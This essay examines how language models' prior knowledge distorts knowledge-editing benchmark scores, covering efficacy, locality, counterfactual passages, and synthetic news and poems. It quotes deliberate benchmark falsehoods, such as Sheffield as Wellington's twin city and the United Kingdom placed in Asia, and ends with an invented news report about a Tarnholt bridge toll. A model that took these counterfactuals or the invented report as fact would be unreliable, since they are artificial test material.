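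The two benchmarks disagree sharply on other methods, even though both filtered out prior knowledge. GRACE had the highest efficacy of seven methods on HalluEditBench and the lowest of six on QAEdit. The most likely reason is that GRACE replaces the model's internal state only when a new input falls close to the stored one, and an instruction such as "Please answer the question" is apparently enough to push the input out of range. In the table above, that instruction alone cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%. A pre-edit score of 0 makes an efficacy score easier to interpret, but the score still applies only to questions asked in the form tested.

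### Reworded questions and chains of facts

A model that fails a question may answer another version of it correctly. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each HalluEditBench question: a rewording, a question whose answer is "yes", one whose answer is "no", a multiple-choice question and a reversed question that asks for the subject. The unedited models had failed all of the original questions but scored above 0 on every type of new question.

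Some of this will be partial knowledge and some will be luck. A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the four-option multiple-choice questions right. A model that always agrees with what it reads gets every question whose answer is "yes" right and every question whose answer is "no" wrong. Filtering on the original question is therefore not enough for generalisation, and each type of question needs its own pre-edit score.

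With those scores as a baseline, the results look much worse. Only simple in-context editing clearly improved generalisation. The other methods improved it slightly or lowered it. GRACE did worst. Despite its high efficacy, models edited with it scored lower than the unedited models on every type of question. Someone who saw only the post-edit scores would have thought GRACE partly worked on questions that the models answered better without it.

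*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found a related weakness with questions containing a negation. Leading methods performed very poorly on even the simplest ones, which suggests that an edit may tie the new answer to the question's wording rather than its meaning. Earlier benchmarks missed this because they had no such questions.

Portability questions, which test chains of facts, have the same problem as reworded ones. If OpenAI's chief scientist changes from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, for instance, the chief scientist's country of birth should change from Russia to Poland. The unedited models again scored above 0 on Huang and colleagues' chains of two to six steps, even though they had failed the first step of every chain. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the final answers directly.

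Long chains also tend to end in answers that are easy to guess. The example chain that Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o goes from the founder of Amazon to the founder's spouse, the spouse's university, the university's city and state, and finally the country, which is the United States. A model could get that answer right without knowing any of the earlier people or places.

In-context editing slightly improved the models' scores on these chains, and most of the other methods lowered them. So a portability score of, say, 30% could mean that the edit helped, did nothing or did harm, depending on the pre-edit score.

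HalluEditBench also measures robustness, which is how often an edited model keeps the new answer when the user repeatedly tells it the answer is wrong. In-context editing and GRACE scored poorly on robustness despite high efficacy. Prior knowledge would probably inflate this score too on an unfiltered benchmark, since a model may be less likely to abandon an answer it learned from many documents than one it acquired in a single edit.

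### Side effects look smaller when there is nothing to change

Prior knowledge can inflate locality scores, even though locality compares the edited model with the unedited one. In ROME's formula, the change to the weights is proportional to $v^* - Wk^*$, the new value minus the value that the matrix already returns. If the model already gives the edit target with near certainty, the two values are almost the same and the weights hardly change. Answers to other questions then stay the same, and the edit gets a perfect locality score.

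Facts the model already knows can inflate the locality score, which is the share of other answers that edits leave unchanged. If a share $k$ of the edited facts is already known, edits to those facts change nothing else, and the remaining edits leave a share $l$ of other answers unchanged, then the reported locality is $k + (1-k)l$. With half the facts known, a reported 90% would mean 80% for the edits that did something. This is an upper limit on the bias, because a model may give the right answer with only moderate confidence, and the editing method will then still change the weights to raise that confidence.

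HalluEditBench offers weak support for this. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and in-context editing left fewer than 40% of the other answers unchanged, far below what older benchmarks usually report. But Huang and colleagues also chose demanding questions, such as who runs OpenAI after an edit about its chief scientist. Yang and colleagues also filtered their questions, but they paired an edit about Grete Stern's husband with a question about a clock tower in London. With such distant questions, ROME's locality on Llama 3 was 92%, even under their realistic procedure. The choice of locality questions probably explains most of the low scores, and neither study isolates the effect of the filter.

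The bias could matter more when researchers apply many edits in a row to one model. If half of 1,000 edited facts are already in the model, only about 500 edits really change it, and the method appears to handle twice as many edits as it can. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing 1,000 QAEdit questions that all of their models had answered incorrectly before editing. After the full sequence of edits, FT-M succeeded on 40.5% of the questions, and the other methods averaged about 3%.

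### Half-known answers are easier to edit in

Both the formula and a filter treat every fact as known or unknown, so neither accounts for answers the unedited model ranks a close second. Two benchmarks with a pre-edit score of 0 can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

The main evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found that MEMIT tends to fail on improbable edit targets. They sampled 200 items from each of several categories, including simple triples, code and mathematics, and measured how probable each edit target was under the unedited Llama 3 8B. When they then edited the items into the model, edits to code and mathematics succeeded much less often than edits to triples.

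This fits the way MEMIT works. The method looks for a change to one internal state that makes the edit target as probable as possible, but a single state has limited influence on the output. A small change is enough if the target is already among the model's most probable answers, but if it starts out much less probable, even the best change may leave another answer more probable.

The experiment doesn't prove that low probability caused the failures, because code and mathematical derivations are also longer than triples, and a change in one line may require changes in several others. Multiplying token probabilities also gives longer texts a lower total probability. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total probability of about 0.00003. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues cut the same items to different lengths and found that longer targets were harder to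 edit in, so length could explain part of the first result. A cleaner test would compare facts of the same form and length that differ only in the probability the model assigns them.

If the relationship holds within a single format, prior knowledge inflates efficacy even on a filtered benchmark. The filter removes facts that the model already produces but leaves in those it comes close to producing. Normalised gain doesn't correct for these remaining facts, because the unedited model scores 0 on them. Measuring the probability of the edit target before the edit would reveal them.

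### Well-known facts can resist a false replacement

In the cases so far, prior knowledge has made edits look better than they are, but it can make them look worse when the edit target is false. For an edit to count as successful, Jiang and colleagues require the target $Y$ to be more probable after the edit, given the prompt $X$, than any other output $Y'$.

$$P(Y \mid X) > \max_{Y' \neq Y} P(Y' \mid X)$$

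An edit can fail because $Y$ is still too improbable or because a rival answer is too probable. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle from 1% to 30%. The edit succeeds if the model had only a vague association with Seattle and "Seattle" is now at 20%, but the same increase fails if the model has seen the true fact thousands of times and "Seattle" is still at 60%. In this case, greater knowledge of the subject lowers the score.

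Benchmark authors often choose such well-known facts on purpose. Zhang and colleagues explain that models tend not to know facts about obscure subjects, so these can't be used to test whether an edit overwrites an old belief. They therefore built their counterfactual dataset around the subjects of some of the most viewed Wikipedia pages, since models are likely to know facts about these subjects well.

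Yang and colleagues' results are weak evidence of this resistance. With teacher forcing, the methods averaged 96.5% on CounterFact's original questions, about the same as on QAEdit, where the edit targets are the correct answers. On reworded questions, however, they averaged 40.5% on CounterFact and 77.9% on QAEdit. CounterFact's average on reworded questions was also lower than QAEdit's when the models wrote freely. An edit may force a false answer to the exact question, while the model returns to the true answer when the question is reworded. But CounterFact's rewordings may simply be harder, or its false answers less plausible. When the models answered the original questions freely, the average was higher on CounterFact than on QAEdit, which is hard to reconcile with strong resistance.

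The usual pre-edit score can't detect this bias. An unedited model scores about 0 on "the Space Needle is in Paris" whether it firmly associates the tower with Seattle or has learned nothing about it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher also has to measure the probability that the unedited model assigns to the true answer.

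## Counterfactual facts and passages about real people and places

The oldest way to keep prior knowledge out of an editing benchmark is to take a real subject and relation and pair them with a false object. The model being edited has probably never seen the resulting counterfactual fact. Later authors had language models expand such facts into paragraphs, press releases and news events, which reintroduced true material.

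### Replacing the object

Meng and colleagues published the best-known set of counterfactual facts, CounterFact, together with ROME in 2022. Jiang and colleagues reproduce one of its records, which replaces Sydney, a real twin city of Wellington, New Zealand, with Sheffield. The record holds a prompt for the model to complete, the true and false answers, and each answer's Wikidata identifier.

The false answer is the same type of thing as the true one, so a city replaces a city and a language replaces a language. This keeps the test fair because, when the model is asked for Wellington's twin city, the edit only has to change which city it names. If the false answer were not a city, the edit would also have to override the model's knowledge that a twin city is a city.

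A model is unlikely to have learned a false fact because hardly anyone writes it down. False facts also stay unfamiliar to new models for longer than recent facts do, which is why Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose not to use recent web pages for DocTER, a benchmark of counterfactual documents. Next year's models should still not have learned the false claim that Sheffield is Wellington's twin city, unless they have been trained on the benchmark.

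A model may assign a high probability to a false answer that it has never seen. Wu, Wang and colleagues describe CounterFact's replacements as low-frequency entities, but their examples include common ones such as London, English, Italy and Google. A model with no information about the French actress Danielle Darrieux could easily output English as her mother tongue, which is the edit target in one of these examples. The risk is highest for obscure subjects and for relations with few possible answers. A replacement may also happen to be true if the relation has more than one correct answer, as with a city's twin towns.

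MQuAKE-CF, a 2023 benchmark, adds portability questions, such as who the British prime minister's spouse is after an edit has changed the prime minister. *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reuses both CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF. For the chained questions, it counts an edit as successful if the model answers any one of three questions correctly. This makes it easier to pass by luck, since a model with a 10% chance of guessing each answer would pass 27% of the time if the guesses were independent.

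### Turning a triple into a paragraph

Wu, Pan and colleagues wanted to test knowledge editing with paragraphs, because new knowledge usually arrives as text. They could take the text for real updates from Wikipedia, but no article supports a false fact. They also doubted that people could write good evidence for something they knew to be untrue, so they used ChatGPT to generate the passages.

The prompt told ChatGPT to turn a fact into a Wikipedia-style paragraph, ignore whether the fact was correct, and write nothing that contradicted it. The prompt included one worked example, in which the Italian truck maker Iveco produces the iPhone 5.

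ChatGPT sometimes contradicted the statement it was given. For example, given the statement that the United Kingdom is in Asia, it wrote a paragraph that placed the country in Europe. Wu, Pan and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to ask ChatGPT whether each paragraph conveyed the original fact, then checked the results by hand and discarded the mismatches. This left 975 paragraphs based on CounterFact and 436 based on MQuAKE-CF, with an average length of about 75 words.

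These checks establish that the paragraph contains the false fact, but they do not control the rest of its content. One printed paragraph moves the American documentary series *Nova* from PBS to the History channel but keeps the real year of its first broadcast, 1974, although the History channel did not exist until 1995. In another, the altered fact is that the original language of *Stacked* was Tamil. *Stacked* is presumably the American television comedy, but ChatGPT described a question-and-answer website. Editing a model with this paragraph would teach it about a different thing with the same name.

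### How much of the Sheffield paragraph is new

Jiang and colleagues also print the paragraph ChatGPT wrote about Wellington and Sheffield. It has four sentences and 86 words, and by a reasonable count it makes 11 statements.

| Sentence | Words | Background | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Sheffield is in South Yorkshire, England; it has an industrial heritage; it has a lively cultural scene | None |
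| 2 | 18 | Its history goes back to the 12th century; it is now modern and diverse | None |
| 3 | 21 | Wellington is a large city; it is in New Zealand's North Island | Sheffield is Wellington's twin city |
| 4 | 29 | The cities are on opposite sides of the world | They have a strong bond; they cooperate in education and business |

Eight of the 11 statements are background, and a model could have learned nearly all of it from any description of the two cities. (The date is imprecise, since the Domesday Book lists Sheffield in 1086.) The worked example in the prompt probably contributed to this mixture. Its paragraph about Iveco and the iPhone 5 is also mostly true, including the details about the company's trucks and the phone's connector and processor.

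A similarity score over the whole paragraph gives most of its weight to the background. If an edited model writes only the first two sentences, which never mention Wellington, it reproduces 36 of the 86 words and gets a ROUGE-L of 59, even though it has learned nothing about Wellington's twin city. The twinning is the one fact the edit was meant to teach, but a model that has learned it and writes only the ten words of the third sentence that state it gets 21.

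A model's background knowledge of Sheffield can help it after an edit without raising its pre-edit score. The question mentions only Wellington, so nothing in it prompts an unedited model to describe Sheffield, and Llama 3's pre-edit ROUGE-L on these paragraphs was only about 16. Once an edit has made the model begin with "Sheffield", the model can supply much of the content from its training and only has to learn the wording. Subtracting the pre-edit score can't remove this advantage, because the unedited model would have started with a different city.

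Wu, Pan and colleagues avoid the problem in their own tests by editing the model with the paragraph but asking only about the altered fact. By this measure, editing with paragraphs is much harder than editing with triples. GPT-J gave the false answer 86% of the time when fine-tuned with LoRA on the bare facts from CounterFact, and 18% of the time when fine-tuned on the paragraphs. With IKE, an in-context editing method, the rate fell only from 90% to 74%, since the model could read the answer in the prompt.

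They attribute the drop to the complexity of the paragraphs, but word order may also contribute. Three of the five printed paragraphs, including the Sheffield one, open with the false object instead of the subject. Training on the Sheffield paragraph teaches the model to predict Wellington from Sheffield, but answering the question requires predicting Sheffield from Wellington. Language models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned in one direction.

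ROME and MEMIT need a subject and an object, so they can't use a paragraph directly. Wu, Pan and colleagues had ChatGPT extract triples from each paragraph, about six on average, to use as edits. For the Sheffield paragraph, the first two triples covered the city's location in South Yorkshire and its 12th-century history, which the target model probably already knew. ROME's success rate on GPT-J fell from 99.6% with the original triples to 16.7% with the extracted ones. In a sample of 100 MEMIT failures, only 22 came from incomplete or ambiguous triples. In the other 78, the model gave either its old answer or an irrelevant one.

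### Press releases and transfers

DocTER's documents resemble news. Wu, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false fact from CounterFact, such as that Lyon's twin city is Manila, and asked for a press release in the style of *The Guardian* that included evidence for the fact. They reviewed every document by hand and kept 3,000 in English and 1,000 in Chinese. The English ones average 370 tokens, about five times the length of the AKEW paragraphs, which leaves more room for background.

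A journalistic style can also weaken the false fact. Wu, Wang and colleagues' worked examples of in-context editing include a document meant to support the claim that Ivanka Trump is Canadian. It says that research suggests she "may hold" Canadian citizenship through her mother, and that critics worry about the implications. A careful reader would conclude that her citizenship is uncertain, but a model that gave this answer after the edit would fail the test.

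DocTER tests reasoning with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Lyon's twin city is the capital of the Philippines. Random guessing would get about half of these right. Llama 2 got 56% after fine-tuning on the documents, and the best method that used the documents directly got 63%, so most of each score could be luck.

*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from an event instead of a fact. In one example, Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. The edited model should then give a new club and league for Messi and no longer name him as Inter Miami's captain. A false event has an advantage over a false triple because it gives a reason for the change and makes clearer which other facts should change with it.

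To build the benchmark, Peng and colleagues wrote templates for 16 types of event, such as a player's transfer to a club. Three annotators listed the facts that each type would change. The researchers then filled the templates with well-known people and organisations from Wikidata and had GPT-3.5 reword the results, which gave 841 events. For questions about future trends, they had GPT-3.5 invent more events and kept 674 of them.

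A model could answer two kinds of question in this benchmark correctly without the edit, by using prior knowledge or even by knowing nothing about the subject. In one example, Messi has left Inter Miami and nobody has named a new captain, so the correct answer to who captains the club is "unknown". A model that had never heard of the club could give that answer before the edit and get full marks.

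The trend questions ask, for example, what will happen to Inter Milan's ticket revenue, and in one version the model chooses among three answers. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the open model TULU 2 on the events, it answered only 4.7% of the factual questions correctly, and its answers to unrelated trend questions did not change. Yet it got 53.9% of the relevant trend questions right, when guessing would give 33%. The edits had apparently taught the model very little, so it probably used common sense to answer many of these questions. A pre-edit score on the trend questions would show whether it did.

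### UnKEBench: contradicting a model or contradicting the facts

Deng and colleagues built their benchmark, UnKEBench, from 1,000 existing texts instead of expanding false triples. The texts come from ConflictQA, which was designed to separate a model's memory from training and text that contradicts that memory, called "counter-memory". They chose this source so that the model being edited would not already hold the edit targets.

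Deng and colleagues then had ChatGPT write a question that each text would answer, a paraphrase of that question, and several short sub-questions with answers of at most 15 tokens. An embedding model scored how well the questions matched the texts and the paraphrases matched the questions, and ChatGPT tried again if a score was too low. Further checks confirmed that names in the questions and answers also appeared in the text. None of the checks that Deng and colleagues list tests whether a text is false.

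A text that contradicts a model's memory can still be true. Suppose a model wrongly identifies a politician as a photographer. A passage that correctly calls him a politician is counter-memory for that model. Another model may already identify him correctly, in which case the passage would tell it nothing new. Deng and colleagues edited Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, but do not name the model whose memory the texts contradict. Jiang and colleagues later used the same texts with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

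Some of the printed texts contain true claims. One describes a politician named George Rankin who served on a city council. The details look invented, but a real George Rankin was an Australian general who sat in parliament. Another places Charles Strachey, the 4th Baron O'Hagan, in the House of Commons from 1868 to 1874. The dates and the parliament are wrong, since the real baron was born in 1945 and sat in the European Parliament, but a model that had learned only that he was a politician would already have part of the answer.

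The clearest discrepancy is in UnKEBench, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a set of counterfactual texts, although the sample they print is a broadly correct account of colour vision. It explains that cone cells at the back of the eye respond to different wavelengths, that most humans have three types, that people who lack one type may be colour-blind, and that some birds and fish have four. One sub-question is what these cells are called, which Llama 3 could almost certainly have answered before any edit.

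This text is probably not counter-memory for a recent model, since many textbooks give the same explanation. Perhaps some items in UnKEBench came from elsewhere, or Jiang and colleagues printed an item from another set. A few printed examples can't show how many of the 1,000 texts are true, so someone would have to check the texts against reliable sources. For measuring prior knowledge, each item's pre-edit score is more useful than the label "counterfactual", because it also identifies false texts that a model can guess.

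### When false facts contradict each other

True facts are consistent with one another, but false ones that a generator model produces separately need not be. The best evidence on this comes from unlearning, which aims to make a model forget chosen knowledge. One approach trains the model on false replacements for the facts it should forget. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, studied such replacements for 200 public figures and distinguished two kinds of conflict:

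- An explicit conflict is a direct contradiction. One passage gives the novelist Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another gives it as Tokyo.
- An implicit conflict appears only when several facts are combined. If one passage changes King's father and another changes his grandfather, the result may be an impossible family.

Implicit conflicts are much harder to find, because each passage looks fine by itself. The *Nova* paragraph contains an implicit conflict within a single text, and only a reader who knows when the History channel started would notice it.

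Ye and colleagues measured conflict between passages by computing a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which training on that passage would change the model's weights. They then compared the gradients in pairs by cosine similarity, which is positive when two passages would move the weights in similar directions and negative when their effects would partly cancel out. In Llama 3 8B, fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages had a negative similarity, compared with nearly half of the pairs of counterfactual passages.

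They then wrote consistent counterfactuals. For each person, they listed facts such as birth date, birthplace, education and family, and had a language model change them together, so that someone born in Beijing was also born in China. The model wrote 500 passages from this false profile, and a text search rejected any that departed from it. The average similarity rose to 0.69, and almost all negative pairs disappeared. Consistency may not be the only reason, because passages that repeat one short profile also share more content than unrelated falsehoods do.

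Consistent passages worked better, but only when no inconsistent ones remained. With the original passages, the model answered 49% of questions about the people it was meant to forget. That figure was 51% when 90% of the passages were consistent and 38% when all of them were. Accuracy on other subjects was about 57% with both the original and the fully consistent passages. This comparison therefore gives little support to Ye and colleagues' suspicion that conflict was also a main cause of damage to unrelated knowledge.

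Conflicts between edits matter only if the model holds several edits at once. Deng and colleagues restored the model after each edit in their main tests, and Wu, Pan and colleagues usually made one edit at a time, so inconsistent passages could not interfere with each other. They could interfere when researchers apply many edits in a row or store them together. Wu, Pan and colleagues tried storing edits together using MeLLo, a method that looks up edits in a memory. On MQuAKE-CF's chained questions, GPT-J's score fell from 29% with one edit in memory to 15% with all of them. Contradictory edits could explain part of this fall, but so could the difficulty of finding the right edit in a larger memory.

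Even fully consistent counterfactuals conflict with the true facts the model retains, and training on many of them may harm the model more broadly. Ye and colleagues tested Llama 3 on HaluEval, a benchmark for made-up answers. The share of responses free of hallucination was 71% before unlearning and between 38% and 45% after training on false replacements. Methods that only made the unwanted facts less probable left it at about 66%. Single edits seem to do far less damage. When Deng and colleagues used UnKE to edit Llama 2 with one UnKEBench passage at a time, the model's factual score on unrelated questions fell from 72.0 to 71.0.

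## Synthetic news reports and poems

Counterfactual passages are about real people and places, so they mix false statements with true ones. A benchmark author can avoid this by having a language model write a news report or poem from scratch. Jiang and colleagues did so for EditEverything, the benchmark they published with AnyEdit in February 2025.

### EditEverything

EditEverything consists of questions with long answers in five areas: mathematics, code, chemistry, news and poetry. The longest answer has 458 tokens, nearly three times the maximum of 156 that Jiang and colleagues report for AKEW. They had GPT-4o write the news and poetry because models may already know real examples.

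The reason is sound, but the paper reports no test of whether the generated items were unknown to the edited models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. It also doesn't include a sample news item or poem, give the prompts, or say whether the news is about invented events. The last omission matters most because, if the prompt only asked for a news report, GPT-4o could have written a new text about an event from its own training data, which the edited models might also know about.

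The instructions in a public copy of Jiang and colleagues' code explain how to download UnKEBench and AKEW but don't mention EditEverything's data or prompts. Other researchers must have obtained the data, since several later papers use them. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of these papers. Its description of the benchmark repeats that GPT-4o wrote these items to make them new to the model, and also mentions no test of whether they were.

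*μKE* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) prints one of the poems. The edit request is "Write a poem inspired by the sound of rain", and the edit target is a particular poem of 12 lines. Any poem about rain would be a good answer, so the unedited model doesn't lack a fact. The edit has to make the model give one fixed answer to an open-ended request, which most users would consider a change for the worse.

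### Generated texts beside public problems

Jiang and colleagues took this precaution only for news and poetry. The other three categories come from public datasets:

- The mathematics items are longer samples from Orca-Math (2024), a set of school-level word problems.
- The code items come from MBPP (2021), about 1,000 beginners' programming problems in Python.
- The chemistry items come from Camel-Chemistry (2023), which has 32 problems for each of 625 subtopics.

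All three were public before Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Neither Alibaba nor Meta, the developer of Llama, has published its full training data, so there is no direct evidence on whether the models trained on these problems.

Results from a weak editing method provide some indirect evidence. When an edit mostly fails, the model's answer depends largely on what it could already write. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DynEdit*, tested MEMIT on EditEverything and got these ROUGE-L scores:

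| Category | Source | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Orca-Math | 41.1 | 77.4 | 36.2 |
| Chemistry | Camel-Chemistry | 46.2 | 72.3 | 26.1 |
| Code | MBPP | 35.4 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| News | GPT-4o | 29.7 | 33.9 | 4.2 |
| Poetry | GPT-4o | 21.3 | 20.8 | −0.5 |

Qwen 2.5 did far better than Llama 3 on the public problems and about the same on the generated texts, as one would expect if Qwen already knew more of the answers. The pattern was less clear in *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared Qwen with the newer Llama 3.1 using BLEU, a score based on matching runs of up to four words. With MEMIT, Qwen was 35 points ahead on mathematics, but also 20 points ahead on news and only 10 on chemistry. Only the mathematics result is consistent across the two comparisons.

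Even there, Qwen may have worked out the answers instead of remembering them. One of the two EditEverything samples that Jiang and colleagues print asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, which many models can calculate. Calculated and remembered answers both count as prior knowledge.

Another example shows how such knowledge can interfere with scoring. The question gives $\log_x(y^3) = 2$ and asks for $\log_y(x^4)$. Since $y^3 = x^2$, $\log_y x$ is $3/2$ and the answer is 6. The edit target is a faulty derivation that ends with $3/8$. Qwen still derived the correct answer after an edit with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but it reproduced the faulty derivation after an edit with AnyEdit. By the benchmark's standard, AnyEdit succeeded and the other two methods failed. The answers produced after the MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits also open with nearly the same sentence as the edit target, so conventional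 phrasing would raise their ROUGE-L scores somewhat.

### What the reported gains can show

Jiang and colleagues report that AnyEdit's largest ROUGE-L gains were on code (60.58%) and news (52.38%). In their text, they don't name the method they are comparing it with or specify whether the gains are percentage points or relative increases. The news figure is probably in points, because in Fu and colleagues' later tests on Qwen, MEMIT scored 34 on news and AnyEdit scored 88, a gain of 54 points or 160%. Neither reading of the code figure fits Fu and colleagues' results well.

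Such gains are good evidence that AnyEdit reproduces these texts better than older methods do, but they don't show how much of each text the model learned from the edit. Fu and colleagues and Tian and colleagues leave the unedited model's scores out of their tables too.

Without those scores, the gains are also hard to compare across categories. On Qwen, AnyEdit beat MEMIT by 54 points on news but only 14 on mathematics, where MEMIT had already reached 77. The two gains are much closer when measured as a share of the gap between MEMIT's score and a perfect score, at 82% for news and 63% for mathematics.

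The benchmark may also be too easy for the best methods. Tian and colleagues tested FT-UKE, a fine-tuning method for long passages. It scored 100 in BLEU on both news and poetry with Llama 3.1, and 99.4 on news and 100 on poetry with Qwen. A score of 100 means the method reproduced every text word for word, so the benchmark cannot measure any further improvement.

### FictionalQA: from a seed to questions

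Kirchenbauer and colleagues built their dataset FictionalQA to study memorisation, not editing, but they describe how they made it in far more detail and have released the code. GPT-4o wrote the whole dataset in four steps.

| Step | What GPT-4o writes | Temperature | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed event | A short premise for an invented event | 1.0 | 100 |
| Fact sheet | A structured outline of the people, places and other details | 0.7 | 100 |
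| Documents | News articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts | 1.0 | 1,500 (15 per event) |
| Questions | Questions with short answers, and each fact as a plain statement | 0.1 | 7,500 (5 per document) |

Temperature controls how often a model chooses a less likely word. If the model gives word $i$ a probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it chooses that word with probability

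$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose two words are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At temperature 0.7 the first word's probability rises to 64%, and at 0.1 to 98%. A high temperature therefore gives more varied events and documents, while a low one keeps the questions close to the text they are about.

Temperature alone may not produce enough variety, because a model can write the same plot in slightly different words. So Kirchenbauer and colleagues told GPT-4o to use some distinctive words and a specific year in each seed. They also steered it away from science fiction and fantasy to make the documents resemble ordinary web pages. This makes the test more realistic, because models quickly learn text that resembles their training data and may handle a story about interstellar travel differently.

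All 15 documents about an event draw on the names, dates and places in the same fact sheet, which helps keep them consistent. After the fourth step, GPT-4o tries to answer each question without the document, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues then remove duplicates. The code is public, so other researchers can generate new events once models have trained on the old ones.

*New News* (2025), by Park and colleagues, is a smaller collection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe it as having 75 hypothetical news articles and 375 questions, which its creators selected and edited by hand. Manual review lets people reject an article that contradicts itself or happens to be true, but it limits how many articles they can produce.

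FictionalQA has 20 times as many documents as New News, but only a third more events if each New News article describes a separate event. The number of events largely determines how precise a score is, because a method that handles one FictionalQA document about an event well will probably do well on the other 14 too. For a method that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 6 points with 75 independent events and 5 points with 100. Treating all 1,500 FictionalQA documents as independent would understate the error at 1.3 points.

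### New facts and new wording

A text can be new to a model in its facts or only in its wording, as with a paraphrase of a real news report. FictionalQA's 15 documents about an event present the same invented facts in different words. A researcher could use one document as the edit target and test the model on the others to see whether it learned the facts or only the wording of that document.

A synthetic news report needs invented facts, but its wording can be conventional, as in most real reports. A poem mainly needs lines that are not in the model's training data, because the usual test is whether the edited model can recite it. A new poem about the sinking of the *Titanic* would fairly test recitation even though every model can already state that the ship sank.

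Whether a text is in the training data is a yes-or-no question, but how much of it a model can predict is a matter of degree. Researchers can measure this with surprisal. If $y_t$ is the next word of the text, $X$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ stands for the words so far, the surprisal of the word is

$$S(y_t) = -\log_2 P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

This logarithm gives surprisal in bits. A word that the model assigns a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. Tian and colleagues use surprisal to decide where to split a passage into chunks for editing.

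Fu and colleagues use a related measure, entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next word. They found that prepositions, pronouns and similar words had low entropy in the unedited model, while names, nouns and verbs had high entropy and were harder to edit in. So most of what the model has to learn from a news report is in a few names and numbers, but ROUGE-L weights every word equally.

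Surprisal measures novelty better than entropy, because a model can assign a very high probability to the wrong word. If it does so for "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle and the text puts the tower in Paris, the entropy is low but the surprisal of "Paris" is high.

Conventional verse might have low surprisal in places. The rain poem rhymes "sigh" with "sky", and few other words could plausibly complete the rhyme after "drawn from weeping". The whole poem is still hard to predict because it has 79 words. Even if their surprisal averaged only 2 bits, the chance of the model writing all of them unprompted would be less than 1 in $10^{47}$. A model that recites the poem after an edit has therefore learned it from the edit. Predictable words do reduce how much the model has to learn, since an average of 10 bits per word would mean five times as much information as an average of 2.

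GPT-4o's poems had the lowest editing scores of any category for every method that Liu and colleagues tested. They attribute this to how much open-ended text varies and how hard it is to reproduce word for word. The open requests probably add to the difficulty, because an edit has to make one poem more probable than all the other poems a model might write about rain.

A model can also write about the right subject without using the right words. When Fu and colleagues edited Qwen with MEMIT, it scored 77 in embedding similarity on the poetry items but only 21 in ROUGE-L. The unedited model might well have reached a similar embedding score just by following the request.

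*μKE* includes a clear example of this from an edit with AnyEdit. Qwen wrote the first line of the rain poem correctly, ended the second with "so spread" instead of "widespread", and drifted into a different poem of 16 lines. AnyEdit edits each chunk assuming that the model has written the earlier ones correctly, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. The two poems have a ROUGE-L of about 32. Most of the matching words are in the first six lines, and after that only words such as "in", "of" and "the" match.

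### Generator models repeat themselves

Generated texts may be less varied than their number suggests, and the strongest evidence for this comes from poetry. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* compared about 5,700 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with about 3,700 from two poetry websites. The generated poems were much more uniform. They tended strongly towards rhyme, four-line stanzas and iambic metre, and certain words were especially common, including "heart", "embrace", "echo" and "whisper".

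The rain poem from EditEverything fits this description closely. It has three rhymed four-line stanzas in a mostly iambic metre, and it contains "heart", "embrace", "echoes" and "whispered". But one poem can't show how uniform the rest of the benchmark is, and GPT-4o is a later model than those in the comparison. A count of rhymes, stanza lengths and common words across all the poems would show how uniform they are.

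The evidence for news is weaker. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used distinctive words, which suggests that they expected repetition. Some of their results on held-out events could mean that models learned general patterns in the documents as well as individual facts.

One way repetition can distort an editing benchmark is by making edits conflict. If any two of 100 news reports have a 1% chance of giving their main character the same name, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs of reports would share a name. In a long sequence of edits, a question about "Mayor Chen" might then have two right answers.

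Second, the target model may already have learned patterns that are common in the generator's text. People have posted ChatGPT's output online since late 2022, and some developers train their models on other models' output. A target model trained on either could predict the names and rhymes GPT-4o often uses, even in a text it has never seen. Using a generator from a different developer doesn't rule this out, so researchers would have to measure the text's surprisal under the target model.

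### A news report from seed to test

This example applies FictionalQA's steps to an invented news report, with "turnstile" and "laundry" as the distinctive words and 2017 as the year. A possible seed is "In 2017, a town stops charging people to cross its footbridge after someone looks through the old accounts."

The fact sheet then supplies the details:

- **Organisation:** the Tarnholt Bridge Trust, which runs the footbridge
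- **Person:** Ilse Quennerby, a retired piano tuner
- **Discovery:** the trust had repaid the loan behind the toll in 1958
- **Money:** a toll of 35p, and £61,000 left in the account
- **Outcome:** the trust will remove the turnstile and pay for a public laundry

A report based on this sheet could read as follows:

> The Tarnholt Bridge Trust will remove the turnstile from its footbridge on Monday and stop charging the 35p toll. Ilse Quennerby, a retired piano tuner, found in the ledgers that the trust had repaid the loan behind the toll in 1958. The trust will spend its remaining £61,000 on a public laundry.

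The edit request should identify this report without revealing its contents, as "What did the Tarnholt Bridge Trust announce on 9 March 2017?" does. "Why did the Tarnholt Bridge Trust abolish its toll?" would reveal the main news, and "Write a news report about a bridge" would have many good answers.

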